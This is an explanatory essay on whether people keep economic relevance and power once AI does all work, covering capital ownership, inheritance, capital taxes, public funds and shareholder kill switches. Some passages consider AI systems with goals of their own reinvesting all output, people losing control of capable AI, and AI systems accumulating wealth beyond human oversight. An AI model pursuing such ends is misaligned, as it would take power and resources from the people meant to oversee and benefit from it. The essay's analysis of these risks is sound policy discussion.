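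An AI system could need little of its output and still leave none for people. Suppose the system in the model has goals of its own and is very patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. It then spends only 1% of its output on those goals, about 12 units a year in the example. If it owns all the capital and nobody can tax it, people still receive nothing because it reinvests the other 99%.

The counterargument therefore works only if somebody who wants the output to go to human consumption can claim it. AI systems that need little for themselves leave more to share, which makes such a claim easier to honour, but they don't create one. Competition could also weaken the claim, because companies that pay out less to people grow faster.

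## Whether ownership would keep people economically relevant

The simplest way to have a claim on what machines produce is to own them. The owner of a robot factory receives its profits, chooses whether to spend or reinvest them, and can tell the managers to make something else. If people owned all the machines, they could lose every job and still direct the whole economy, like the islanders with 19 machines each in the toy economy. This is probably the best argument that people could stay relevant without working. It depends on how many people own something, and on whether legal ownership still gives them control.

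### What a small holding could be worth

Suppose three people each earn $50,000 a year and will lose their jobs to machines in ten years. Until then they live on their wages and reinvest everything their shares earn. The table shows how much their shares would bring in each year, after inflation, once the wages stop.

| Shares owned today | If shares return 5% a year | 20% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
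| $50,000 | $4,100 | $61,900 | $206,800 |
| $20,000 | $1,600 | $24,800 | $82,700 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At a 5% return, shares worth $50,000 today replace less than a tenth of the lost wage. At 20% they more than replace it, and at 30% so does the $20,000 holding. The person with no shares gets nothing at any rate of return, and after ten years has no pay to save from. Growth can then help that person only through family, charity or the government. The returns in the table are averages. Someone whose shares were all in a company that AI competitors ruined would do no better than someone with no shares.

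In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. If output grew a hundredfold and all of it went to shareholders in these proportions, households in the poorer half would receive, on average, twice today's average income. If output grew only tenfold, they would receive a fifth of today's average. The 42% of Americans who own no stock would receive nothing in either case.

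### Why saving and inheritance could decide who owns what

Trammell and Patel's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. The difference lies in what happens to returns when owners add more machines:

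capital income = amount of capital × return on capital

Suppose owners add 10% more machines. If there aren't enough workers to run them, the return on each machine might fall by 15%. Capital income then falls by 6.5%, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment. Capital and labour complement each other in this case, so saving by the rich eventually helps workers. But if the new machines need no workers, the return might fall by only 2%. Capital income then rises by 7.8%, and owners who keep saving take a growing share of total income.

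Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States. They expect AI and robotics to change this. Their argument requires only that machines are abundant and that every good has a machine-made version or a close substitute, so it could hold even if some jobs remained.

Today, people without family money can build wealth by saving from their pay or founding a company. If machines did all the work, including starting companies, people's wealth would depend on how much they inherited and how much they saved. Suppose two sisters each inherit $1 million and earn 20% a year. One spends half her income and the other spends a tenth. After 50 years the first has $117 million and the second has $3.9 billion. A third sister who spent her whole inheritance could never earn it back.

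Rich families might also earn higher returns. Most small investors can't buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Poorer Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes their workers more productive.

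Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, above 0.9 for stock. The highest figure on record for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital, income would be about as unequal as ownership of the capital that earned it.

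### The tax that Trammell and Patel propose

They propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living.

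The tax would have to cover most of the world because investors can move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At an annual return of 5%, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might also soon become too powerful for the others to punish.

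A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would discourage saving less than redistributing capital would. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this but point out that the tax wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. They want to spread power as well as income, which requires the state to redistribute capital itself.

### Diminishing returns and the cost of the tax

Capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100%. Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that owners add machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and give them the return they want on their savings. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. If a shortage of land or anything else pushes the return below that, owners stop adding machines and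 labour keeps part of the income.

The 33% hurdle is easier to clear than it looks, because chips lose value largely when better ones come out. The owner of an old chip loses money but can buy more computing with the same sum next year. Albrecht's general point still holds, and nobody knows whether returns would stay high enough forever. But even if capital's share stopped rising at 80%, owning capital would matter far more than it does now.

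Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers during the transition. Suppose savers insist on 5% a year after tax. If governments take half of the return, machines must earn 10% before tax. Investors would then build fewer machines, and workers with less equipment would earn less. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people can spend their money instead of investing it.

This is a good argument about wages, but it leaves out what governments do with the revenue. Workers could still be better off if they received it. The effect on wages should also fade as machines become able to run without workers, since wages in Restrepo's model eventually stop depending on the amount of compute. The main drawback would be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept.

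### Whether the premises fit together

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that AI could become so capable and yet remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. Thompson thinks people would more likely lose control of such an AI. If they kept control and everything became abundant, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

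The premises don't strictly contradict each other, since a very capable system might still do as its owner asks. But each needs its own argument, and Trammell and Patel mostly explore what would follow if Piketty's model came true.

Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from their premises and calls it basic maths. He objects to their unstated premises: that people remain the main owners, that they can still make sensible decisions about investments they barely understand, and that governments respect property on any scale yet can tax it heavily. He doubts that these conditions could last. If the law let AI systems own property, the ones that invested best would end up with most of it. If it didn't, he thinks AI systems would find it hard to do business.

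The second half of this dilemma seems weak, because employees trade on behalf of companies all the time without owning what they sell. The doubt about property rights is harder to answer. A share is an entry in a register, and it has value only while courts and police enforce the owner's claim. Owners who no longer contributed to production or defence would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled those institutions. Mowshowitz notes that wealthy groups without power have often lost their property.

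### How owners could lose control and keep their title

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence that people have over institutions. People use explicit influence when they vote or choose what to buy, and they have implicit influence because institutions can't function without them. For example, a hospital that treats its nurses badly enough will run out of nurses, even if nobody campaigns for better conditions. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of what keeps economies and governments serving people is implicit influence, and that we easily overlook it because we have never lived without it.

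Owning shares gives people explicit influence over a company, but competition could make them lose money by using it. Suppose two freight companies have human shareholders. One company's board spends a week reviewing each large purchase, while the other lets an AI system decide in a minute. The slower company pays more for ships and loses customers, so its shareholders tell the board to stop the reviews. They still own their shares, and they earn more than before. But if every freight company stops its reviews, any company that brought them back would lose business.

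The owners may also lose the ability to judge the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and at too large a scale for close human oversight. They also expect people to stop training for work that machines will soon do, leaving fewer people able to check it. Companies could spend part of their growing profits lobbying against rules that slow them down. States might resist less once they no longer needed their citizens' labour, for the reasons L Rudolf L gives.

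Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't measure how fast it is happening. Owners can also delegate without losing control, as shareholders already do when they leave most decisions to managers. The freight company's owners still have control if they can afford to change course. One way to check is to look at whether owners ever overrule the system and how much business they lose when they do.

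### A foundation that nobody owns

Kulveit has also described a case in which no human owners remain. A wealthy philanthropist sets up a foundation to make scientific progress and puts AI systems in charge of it, because people would be less likely to stick to its mission. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests what they earn. Even if the philanthropist later has second thoughts, no person receives the income or has any say in how the foundation uses it.

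The AI systems do exactly what their founder asked, so they aren't misaligned in the usual sense. People may benefit from the discoveries if they can afford to buy them. But the foundation's wealth no longer belongs to anyone who consumes, and it could grow very large. Suppose the foundation starts with 1% of all capital and, like everyone else, earns 20% a year. If it reinvests all its returns while people spend half of theirs, it will own more than half of all capital after 53 years.

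American law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel point out that this rule would have little effect if returns were many times higher. Governments could set stricter limits, and they have done something similar before. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished fee tails, which had let landowners tie up estates for their descendants.

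### Whether AI systems could invest faithfully for people

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren doubts that people would stay in charge if AI systems did the investing and handed the profits to their human owners. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed a lot of investment. They still lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years, even in countries that had no political revolution.

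Beren's explanation is that most of the growth came from new kinds of business, which industrialists understood better than landowners did. Buying a little of everything would have solved the problem, but that is difficult even now, because an ordinary index fund holds large established companies and misses most start-ups.

Some readers objected that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that are still noble today and leaves out families such as the French royals. Both could be right, since a family can stay comfortable while its share of a growing economy becomes tiny. Beren expects people's living standards to improve even as their share shrinks.

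Beren also argues that owners must capture all the gains to keep their share. If 1% of the wealth leaks away in each round of investment, the original owners' share keeps shrinking. At that rate, their share halves after 69 rounds, which takes most of a lifetime if a round lasts a year but less than six years if it lasts a month. At 10%, it falls below half after seven rounds.

For ownership to fail to keep people economically relevant, the wealth also has to go to something other than people. When a start-up's founder gets rich at the investors' expense, the money still belongs to a person. People would lose it if AI systems could keep what they earned, or if the systems put it into something like Kulveit's foundation.

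One reader replied to Beren that good alignment would remove the problem. The reader argued that the Industrial Revolution would not have left aristocrats behind if they had owned half of the capital and if half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. This seems right about income. People wouldn't need to understand the new industries if AI systems that understood them worked loyally for people.

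Loyal investment would do less to protect people's control over production. Even if every owner had a perfectly faithful AI system, most of the wealth would end up with owners who told it to reinvest everything, rather than with those who told it to build parks. Owners could change their instructions at any time, so people would still have the power to direct production, but the more they used it for things other than reinvestment, the faster they would lose it.

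Faithful investment also doesn't help people who have no money to invest. People who do have money would need to be able to withdraw it, replace the system that manages it, and have a second system from another company check the accounts. Without that check, an owner who received a 19% return might never learn that it should have been 20%.

### What different policies protect

Two people could each receive $2,000 a month, one from a government benefit and the other from shares, and have very different amounts of power. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) therefore evaluates eleven policies on welfare and resilience, and separately on agency and democratic empowerment. It also assesses how feasible each policy is and whether it would work in different scenarios.

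*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. The table compares the proposals by three kinds of relevance.

| Policy | Income | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Depends on the state continuing to pay | None | Only through voting and regulation |
| Public fund | Dividends that the state passes on | Collective | Through the state, which votes as a shareholder |
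| Shares for everyone | Dividends paid directly | Personal | Each person's own shareholder vote |
| Shares with "kill switches" | Dividends paid directly | Personal | Each person can also shut some machines down |

Cash is the quickest way to replace a wage. A second paper from Google DeepMind, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated multi-agent evaluation to assess 24 measures and recommends starting with a negative income tax. For example, the government could guarantee everyone $20,000 a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar they earn. Someone earning $10,000 would then receive $15,000, for a total of $25,000. People would still have a reason to work while there were jobs, but they would own no more than before.

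Payments like these need a source of revenue that grows as wages shrink. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP. This assumes that the public receives 15% of those profits, and raising the share to about 33% halves the productivity required. Dividing the 11% by the public's share gives the profits needed to pay for the whole scheme, which are 73% of GDP at a 15% share and a third of GDP at 33%. Governments might later tax what AGI systems accumulate for themselves, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest in *The future of tax policy*.

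Raising the money could be hardest early on, if "so-so" automation replaces many workers but saves little. Trammell told Patel that this was possible but unlikely to last, because technology that could replace so many people would probably make the economy grow quickly. Imas worries that governments, which acted fast in the pandemic because unemployment jumped, might not do so if people gradually moved into worse-paid jobs.

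A public fund would give people a collective stake in AI companies as well as an income. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would charge the biggest AI companies a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, and pay everyone dividends from the shares, as Santens explains in *A tax system built on labor*. It is based on an idea that its originators defend in LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left*.

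The magazine Prospect doubts that such a fund could be large enough, since American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Replacing a tenth of that would take $1.2 trillion a year, which would require a $30 trillion fund if it paid out 4% of its value annually, or a $6 trillion fund if it could pay out 20%. A fund of a given size would therefore replace more income if returns were very high, which is also when people would need it most.

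The profits from AI automation might not go to AI companies. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, rather than to the railways' engineers and owners. A fund that owned shares in every large company would be a safer way to replace wages than one that owned half of a few AI companies.

The choice between a public fund and personal shares depends partly on whom people trust. A fund can vote as one large shareholder, while millions of small shareholders rarely act together. But whoever runs the government decides how the fund votes and could stop the dividends. People with their own shares would keep receiving dividends even if the company moved abroad. But they could also sell the shares, spend the money and be left with neither a wage nor capital, so Trammell and Ho suggest the state might restrict sales.

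Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show how far control could go. People who could turn off some of the machines would have power similar to that of striking workers. This would be risky if the machines ran a water supply or a power grid. Trammell and Ho also consider the opposite view, that governments might keep supporting people without work, as they do pensioners.

Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses, might also give people political power once their labour lost its value. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and would give the state a reason to want fewer people around. Kill switches would stop machines without directly hurting anyone, but they would still give the state that reason, and a government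 that no longer needed its citizens would have every reason to remove the switches. People would have to secure kill switches, or any large transfer of shares, while they still had votes and bargaining power.
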